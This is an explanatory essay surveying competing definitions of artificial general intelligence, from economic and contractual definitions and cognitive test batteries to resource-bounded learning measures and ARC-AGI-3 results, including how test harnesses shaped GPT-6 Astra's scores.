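Practical definitions of AGI set a threshold of performance and ignore how a system reaches it, much as a driving examiner can decide whether someone drives well enough without a theory of how the brain controls a car. People can apply these definitions without calculating a Legg-Hutter score or settling whether the machine understands what it is doing.

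These definitions also pick out events that people have to prepare for. A labour ministry planning its retraining budget needs to know when machines will do bookkeeping well, whether or not they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, suggests triggers of this kind for revising government plans. One is an AI system that can complete a weeks-long software project by itself, and another is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials could watch for either event without a theory of learning.

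This is a strong case for practical definitions, provided it is clear in advance which tasks count and who judges the results. The definitions in use differ a good deal on both points.

### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard, this means a system must be capable across many kinds of work and able to do that work without a person directing every step. The Charter does not specify who decides when a system has reached the threshold of "most" work.

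Other companies' definitions sound similar but set different thresholds. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, quote Google's, which requires AI to be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that exactly equalled people at everything would be AGI for Google but not for OpenAI, whose Charter requires AGI to "outperform" humans. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes a common view on which AGI matches people at all tasks, so one failure would disqualify a system. Fletcher and Khan add that none of these companies specifies which humans it means. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

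The wording also changes as people repeat it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives OpenAI's definition as doing all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. This requires more breadth than the Charter's definition but less skill. OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

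Fletcher and Khan describe a version that is easier to test, proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived, a term he prefers to AGI. The weighting can change the result. In an economy with one job that pays $500,000 and nine that pay $50,000 each, an AI that passes for only the nine lower-paid jobs covers 47% of total pay and falls short, while an AI that passes for only the $500,000 job covers 53% and qualifies.

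Mann's test has a better judge than the Charter does, because the judge is an employer, who loses money by hiring badly. But someone still has to add up the results across the economy, which changes in response to the machines.

### When the economy moves

The games researcher Julian Togelius objects to the Charter's wording in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024). He argues that if machines outperform people at most economically valuable work, that work will become less valuable and people will move to something else. A thousand years ago, hardly anyone could have imagined a financial controller or a software developer. Togelius thinks it preposterous to claim that a technology would beat us at jobs we invent in response to it.

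In a simple example, people in an economy earn 100 in total, including 60 for tasks that a new AI system does better than they do. Competition among sellers of the system then cuts the price of those tasks from 60 to 6. The people who used to do them find new work that the system cannot do, and earn 60 again. The total is now 6 + 40 + 60 = 106, and the system's tasks make up about 6% of it. The system met the Charter's threshold when it arrived because it outperformed people at 60% of valuable work, but a few years later it is far below the threshold, even though it performs no worse than before.

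The obvious reply is to fix the list of jobs at a particular date. If the list and its weights come from the year before the system arrived, the answer stays at 60% however prices change afterwards. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economic work, in effect does this by drawing its tasks from 44 existing occupations. Forecasters can also use a fixed list, because the question doesn't change while they wait for the answer.

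The date of the list matters a great deal. A list from the year 1000 would consist mainly of farm work, and tractors and harvesters now outperform people at much of it without being intelligent at all. Conversely, Togelius argues that a language model sent back to that time with a computer and a large battery could not milk a cow or harvest wheat, and that the economy could support only a few advisers. A sensible list therefore has to be recent, and a single system has to do most of the work on it. The Charter does not strictly require a single system, because it says "systems".

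A fixed list also makes the definition less useful. In the example, a ministry that knew only the 60% figure might expect mass unemployment, even though everyone found new work. To predict that people would find new work, the ministry would need to know whether the system could learn the new jobs too.

Togelius's argument is weakest on this point. Ploughs and looms could not learn new jobs, so history shows only that people find new work when the machines are narrow. If a machine could learn any new job as quickly and cheaply as a person, it would take the new jobs as well, and it would stay above the threshold however the economy changed. The objection defeats a definition based on a system's present skills at a changing set of jobs, but it does not show that no machine could meet the Charter's definition permanently. Togelius, however, concludes that AGI is a useless concept.

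### The AGI clause

For several years, a large amount of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the resulting clause through OpenAI's announcements. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's access to later technology would be restricted if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The decision therefore belonged to OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI.

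A 2023 agreement, which the companies did not publish, added a financial test. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Applying this test would have required someone to estimate future profits, although it looks more objective than the Charter. The estimate would have been necessary because the wording that Willison quotes concerns the ability to generate the profits, whereas Fletcher and Khan describe a requirement to generate them.

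Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on competition. A system that would earn $100 billion without competition might never do so if a rival sold an equally good one, because prices would fall. The test makes more sense as a contract term, since it stopped OpenAI from cutting off Microsoft before OpenAI's systems could earn investors their full return.

The clause gave both companies non-technical reasons to care about the definition. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness. According to Fortune, Wired reported that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare AGI. Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two later versions of it were already a form of AGI.

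In October 2025 the two companies took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from OpenAI's board. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel agreed, the revenue-sharing arrangement would end. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 either way, and would cover models built after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

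The companies seem to have dropped both two months later. Under the amended agreement of 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's announcement (2026) mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports that it is. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The two companies had more at stake in a workable definition than anyone else, and they replaced it with fixed dates and a payment cap.

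### Levels and cognitive tests

Researchers have mostly tried to define AGI by cognitive ability instead of by pay. The best-known attempt is *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first released in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024. They rate a system separately on performance and generality, which Agüera y Arcas also separates. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

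| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than every human |

A general system has to perform at the given level on most tasks, but not necessarily all. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" and found no system that was both competent and general.

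The word "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human level, which is an easier standard for any specialised skill. The median human cannot translate Japanese at all, so a system that translated it badly would meet that standard but fall well short of the median translator.

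Fletcher and Khan approve of treating AGI as a path with several stages, but point out that the levels leave open which tasks count and how to sample them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in 2026, addresses part of this problem. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive abilities, such as learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing a system's results in each with the range of results among human adults. This produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which is more informative than a single level but doesn't give the yes-or-no answer that a contract needs.

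*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does produce a single number. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To decide what that covers, they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. They took ten domains from it and gave each 10% of the total:

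- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning on unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 out of 10. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, because neither could keep what it learned in one conversation for later ones.

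This is the most explicit of the practical definitions, and an outsider who disagrees with a score can point to the domain they dispute. But a system could score 90% without being able to form lasting memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. A person with severe amnesia would struggle in most jobs, so a system near the top of this scale might still do badly by the Charter's definition. The equal weights are also a choice that psychology does not dictate. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, nearly all of whom can form memories and recognise objects, and it was not designed to find the abilities that machines lack.

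### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

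The description suits Amodei's purpose of thinking through what AI might do for medicine and the economy, because a million fast researchers would affect the world far more than one of equal talent. But it mixes a system's ability with the amount of hardware that runs it, so the same model could meet the definition in a large data centre but not in a small one. Amodei also didn't propose a test or a judge. Nobel Prizes reward discoveries, so there is no standard level of performance that all winners share.

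Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also used a much weaker standard. Fletcher and Khan report that she has suggested some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing Claude's coding, which she compared with that of the company's best engineers. Coding would be one of the many fields that "powerful AI" requires.

### Questions that someone has to resolve

Forecasting sites need a definition that a stranger can apply years later. Metaculus, a site where anyone can post predictions, has two long-running questions about AGI. Each lists four tests that one unified system must pass.

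| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test the meaning of ambiguous pronouns | Average 90% on a broad question-and-answer test, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in a programming test at the first attempt |
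| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The exact thresholds are a strength, but results on fixed tests may not reflect the ability the tests were meant to indicate. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so it could fail the weaker question even if it were proving new theorems. The stronger question requires a robot to build a model car, whereas Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI. A system could therefore transform office work for years before Metaculus resolved the stronger question.

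The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, relies on judgement instead. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters predict whether most members of the institute's expert panel will agree that such a system exists. This avoids tying the question to tests that may become outdated, but it makes the answer depend partly on the panel's opinion.

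Forecasts change a great deal with the wording of the question. The RAND report cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. RAND attributes the 69-year gap to the second milestone requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation", which is a reason not to read too much into any single date for AGI. RAND also found that forecasters disagree even when they share a definition and the same information, so better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement.

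### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

On 1 September 2026, the *Sources* podcast released an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Fortune had noted Altman's retreat from the term a year earlier, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles gave AGI less prominence than its Charter had.

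Two days after the podcast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Forlini reports that Brockman thought the model's ability to operate a computer might mark the start of that era, and that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of in the single moment he once expected.

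Brockman did not officially declare AGI, and Business Standard found no formal claim of it in the launch materials. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, whatever he believed personally, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, the answer was that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, and that Brockman now regarded it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this answer from the news site The New Stack and concludes that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI had nothing to lose by using as one. A year earlier, the same remarks from Brockman could have started a process that cost Microsoft money, but by September 2026 they had no contractual effect.

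OpenAI's Charter is the natural standard for judging the claim, and Astra showed progress on autonomy. Business Standard reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at 75 minutes each. On AutomationBench, which tests whole business workflows, Astra scored 41.4%. These figures do not show whether Astra outperforms people, because they don't include the percentage of tasks that professionals would complete.

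GDPval would have been more relevant, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, on which Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That ranking doesn't show how either model compares with human professionals, but Astra's lower rank on the most relevant test makes a claim about economic work harder to support.

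OpenAI's most striking result was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, though the score fell to 62.7% with the standard harness. The foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were concerned that OpenAI had quietly changed several of its figures after the launch. One was Astra's rate of false statements, which went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back.

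Outside researchers also disputed the claim itself. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, which would mean that Astra cannot do "all cognitive tasks". But the Charter requires only most economically valuable work, which includes few of the things an eight-year-old can do, so these failures would not show that Astra falls short of the Charter's definition.

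Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also objected that OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans or what tools the system may use. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but it does not show that Astra falls short of AGI, because that judgment would also require a stable definition.

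Ben Goertzel judged by his own experience, telling Musser that Astra only did faster what he could have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, according to Business Standard, then announced its arrival again on 7 September. Without an agreed test, nobody can show which date was wrong.

### A scale instead of a threshold

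In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). The logarithm of perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

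On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 assigned a typical probability of 37% to the correct next piece of text, GPT-4 40%, and the later model 47%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), this range is an extrapolation, and Pachocki does not claim to know what the new capabilities would be.

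He wanted to set limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better. OpenAI soon adopted the idea as company policy. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it, alongside other tests, to set capability thresholds. Both proposals require choosing a threshold, but not deciding whether a system is AGI.

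Perplexity is closer to the mathematical tradition than any definition based on jobs, because Solomonoff's bound concerns almost the same quantity. As a practical standard it has serious gaps, several of which Pachocki listed himself. Developers use different test data, so their numbers are not comparable. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. OpenAI wants limits on how smart machines become "relative to people", but nothing on the perplexity scale marks the human level.

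## General intelligence defined as efficient learning with limited resources

The ideal Bayesian agent has unlimited time to think, and practical definitions are mostly about what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Several researchers think both approaches leave out the main point, which is that an agent needs intelligence because it knows too little and can't compute everything. In their view, a machine that already had the answer to every question, or could check every possibility before acting, wouldn't need intelligence.

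Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, points out that with enough examples even a lookup table predicts accurately, because it will have seen every case before. He judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns what caused the examples. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would call such a table intelligent if it did well across all environments, however much memory it needed.

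### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

The AI researcher Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He uses "insufficient" to mean that the system's hardware is finite, and that tasks can arrive at any moment, have deadlines, and can be about anything. The system therefore regularly meets questions that its knowledge doesn't settle.

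A system with limited resources can't update exactly as Bayes' rule requires. One observation can change the probability of every hypothesis, and a system that must answer within a second doesn't have time to revise them all. It has to choose which beliefs to consult, and it might answer differently if it had more time.

Wang built a program on this principle, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). It gives each belief two numbers, the proportion of the evidence in its favour and a confidence that grows with the amount of evidence. After three successes in four trials, the proportion is 0.75 and the confidence, on the usual setting, is 0.8. After 300 successes in 400 trials, the proportion is the same but the confidence is above 0.99. Cox's argument for probability assumes a single number for each statement, so it doesn't apply to NARS. A Bayesian agent can record the same difference,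 but only by keeping a distribution over possible success rates.

In 2018 Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis published a survey in which several hundred people rated their agreement with definitions of intelligence from the literature. Wang's definition of machine intelligence drew the most agreement. Such a vote mainly shows that a definition fits what people already mean by the word. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, lists four criteria that Wang adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: fit with existing usage, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness for science. Carnap allowed a definition to depart from usage when that helped science, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.

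The main weakness of Wang's definition is that it's inexact. It specifies the conditions under which a system must adapt but doesn't measure how well it adapts, so it can't rank two systems that both qualify. It also implies that AIXI isn't intelligent, since AIXI never runs short of computation. But Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that adaptation with limited resources implies the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. If so, Wang keeps the content of Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition and drops only their scale and the agent with unlimited computation at the top of it.

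### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, found a way to include limits without giving up the scale. He calls it bounded optimality. The ideal agent takes the best action, whatever it costs to find. Russell asks which program, running on a given machine, gets the best results:

best program = arg max(l ∈ L(M)) V(l, M, E)

Here L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, E is a class of environments, and V is the expected utility when M runs program l in E. Slow thinking needs no separate penalty, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

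Suppose a machine sorts parcels that arrive one per second, and a late decision counts as a mistake. A quick rule takes 0.2 seconds and is right 70% of the time. A longer check takes 0.9 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and an exact method takes 4 seconds and is always right. The longer check is the best choice, since the exact method always finishes too late. On a machine five times as fast, the exact method takes only 0.8 seconds and is the best choice. On a machine a quarter as fast as the first, only the quick rule meets the deadline, so it is the best choice even though it gets three parcels in ten wrong.

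Russell keeps much of the Legg-Hutter approach, including expected results over a class of environments, but drops the assumption that the same agent is best on all hardware. His definition still needs weights for the environments, so the problem of choosing a prior remains. Finding the best program can also be much harder than running it. Russell leaves that search to the designer, who may have years to find a program that the machine has only a second to run.

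### Skill for a given amount of experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, considers a different limited resource. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by supplying training data or building it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. He made this precise with three quantities, each measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

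- Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system had before it started. (This is not a prior in the Bayesian sense.)
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system received during training, relative to the same length.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that someone could not get from the shortest program that fits the training examples.

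Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and the shortest program that fits the training examples supplies 60 of those bits. The generalisation difficulty is 0.4. One learner starts with 20 relevant bits and receives the other 80 in training, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4 times the value of the skill. A second learner starts with the same 20 bits but keeps forgetting what it learns, and receives 180 bits in training before it reaches the same skill. It scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2 times the value of the skill. If the training examples had covered everything in the task, the difficulty would be zero and both learners would score zero, however well they performed.

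Bennett's 2025 survey describes Chollet's measure as a descendant of the Legg-Hutter score. Both use Kolmogorov complexity and average over many tasks. Chollet drops the demand for success in every computable environment and concentrates on tasks that people can learn. He also lowers the score for what the system already knew or was shown. Bennett (2022) objects in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* that the dependence on Kolmogorov complexity makes Chollet's formula incomputable, like AIXI, and probably subjective.

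The formula also has no term for computing time. Two learners that reach the same skill from the same information get the same score, even if one computed for a second and the other for a century. In this respect, Chollet's definition is closer to Hutter's than to Wang's or Russell's.

### Bennett's objection to software minds

Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University thinks the first mistake is treating intelligence as a property of software. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it. Suppose one robot is wired to turn left when its program outputs a 1, and another is wired to turn right. The same program can steer the first robot away from a wall and the second into it.

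Bennett writes the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware or interpreter, and f₃ the world in which someone judges success. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result, so he considers claims about performance based on f₁ alone pointless. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. Bennett says AI theorists have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. His main example is AIXI, whose place at the top of the Legg-Hutter ranking depends on the reference machine.

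This is a good objection to ranking programs in the abstract, but it is weaker when the hardware is specified, as in Russell's definition. Once everyone has agreed on the robot, they can determine objectively which program hits the wall less often.

Bennett's own theory replaces programs with a finite "vocabulary", the set of facts that a particular body's circuitry can make true or detect. A policy is a constraint on what the system may do, and it is "weaker" if it permits more. For example, the rules of chess are weaker than a list of the games someone has watched, because the list permits only those games and the rules permit every legal game. Bennett's learner favours the weakest hypothesis that fits the past, whereas AIXI favours the shortest.

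He proves that weaker policies are more likely to work for a larger task. Suppose there are ten further decisions that the larger task might or might not require. A policy that permits three of them works for 2³ of the 2¹⁰ possible larger tasks, or one in 128. A policy that permits six works for one in 16. Each additional permitted decision doubles the chance, much as shortening a hypothesis by one bit doubles its weight in the universal prior.

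The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other distribution would favour some goals over others, but a uniform distribution is still a choice of prior, and it depends on the vocabulary used to count tasks. He answers that the vocabulary belongs to a physical body, so a theorist isn't free to pick it. This improves on a freely chosen reference machine, but it doesn't justify treating all tasks as equally likely. The experimental support is also narrow. It comes from tests on binary arithmetic, in which choosing weak policies improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing simple ones.

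Bennett keeps Legg and Hutter's wide range of tasks but drops their preference for simplicity. He also drops their separation between an agent and its goals, because in his theory a body already implies certain goals. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes all the same tasks and some more. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as a good translator and a good plumber, who can each do something the other can't. Bennett counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

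### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of learning efficiency comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions used static puzzles, in which the solver inferred a rule from a few examples. The third, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games.

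Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls or the aim. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. The first level is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

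For each level a system finishes, the foundation divides the human baseline by the number of actions the system took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level. The ratio can go slightly above 1, but a cap stops one lucky shortcut from inflating the score for a whole game, in which later levels count for more.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. That is only partly right, because reasoning steps don't count as actions. A system can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, so AIXI's unlimited computation would not count against it. The test measures how efficiently a system uses experience, but not how well it works with limited computation, which Wang and Russell also care about.

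ARC Prize (2026) announced the test by saying that humans score 100%, which means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person may well fail. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the players who completed it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

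According to the paper's April revision, the best score at launch on the semi-private set of 55 games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's launch announcement gave 0.26% for frontier AI. The foundation stops a run once a system has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any finished level earns at least about 4%. The scores were therefore low because the models finished hardly any levels, not because they finished them slowly. In the paper's example of a five-level game, finishing only the first level at human pace earns 6.7%.

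Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Rapid improvement came within six months. In July, Claude Opus 5 took a wide lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* counted six of the 25 public games as solved. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that passes the game to the model) and 99.9% with another.

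### Why the harness matters to learning

To learn a game, a player has to remember what it discovers from one move to the next. Whether a model can do this depends partly on the harness, which determines what information the model retains.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the test harness can affect a model's score. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

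By the time of Astra's release the foundation was reporting two conditions. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which in Astra's case preserve the hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

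| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at the "none" setting than without it at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this result. It also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7% with that same harness.

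TNW's title is overstated, however. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July experiment but scored only 38.3%, even on public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones. Good memory was evidently necessary for Astra's result, but most of the gap between the two scores probably comes from the models themselves rather than their memory features.

The adapter score seems more relevant for comparing a model's ability to learn with a person's. People don't lose their train of thought between moves, so the adapter is closer to what the human testers had. The Standard harness is more like giving the game to someone with a notebook but no lasting memory. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions too, and it needs a common interface to compare models from different companies.

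The adapter also differs from a harness designed around the games because, according to ARC Prize, it supplies memory but no strategy. A harness written by a team at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The first result owed a lot to the people who wrote the harness.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, which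 fitted a whole sequence of moves on one line.

Astra was far less economical with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A definition that counted computation as well as experience would have to account for this difference.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but stops short of calling Astra AGI because the test is limited in scope. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A system could learn them all quickly and still be slow to learn how to run a laboratory or calm an angry customer. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and 55 puzzle games test only a small sample of those skills.

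Prior knowledge is a further difficulty, because a count of actions captures the experience in Chollet's ratio but not what the model already knew. The foundation tries to control for this by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones. It still warns in its paper that developers could train a model on large numbers of similar games. It also reports that, on an earlier version of the test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the name of the test. Astra's action counts can't show whether it handled unfamiliar games through general ability or through extensive practice on similar ones. Human players have practice too, from years of video games and ordinary life.

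The ARC Prize Foundation describes its purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and it expects that gap to keep moving. This follows from the definition, because a claim about every human skill is always open to another test, though critics might call it shifting the goalposts. AGI in this sense would arrive when people could no longer devise tasks that humans learn easily and machines don't. The foundation is now considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

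## How the definitions judge the same system, and the case for dropping the term

A system can meet one definition of general intelligence and fail another even when everyone agrees on what it can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, sorts definitions by whether a system must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them. It also sorts them by which tasks count, from anything at all to only the important things that humans can do. This classification leaves out some other differences that can affect whether a system qualifies, such as whether slow computation counts against it.

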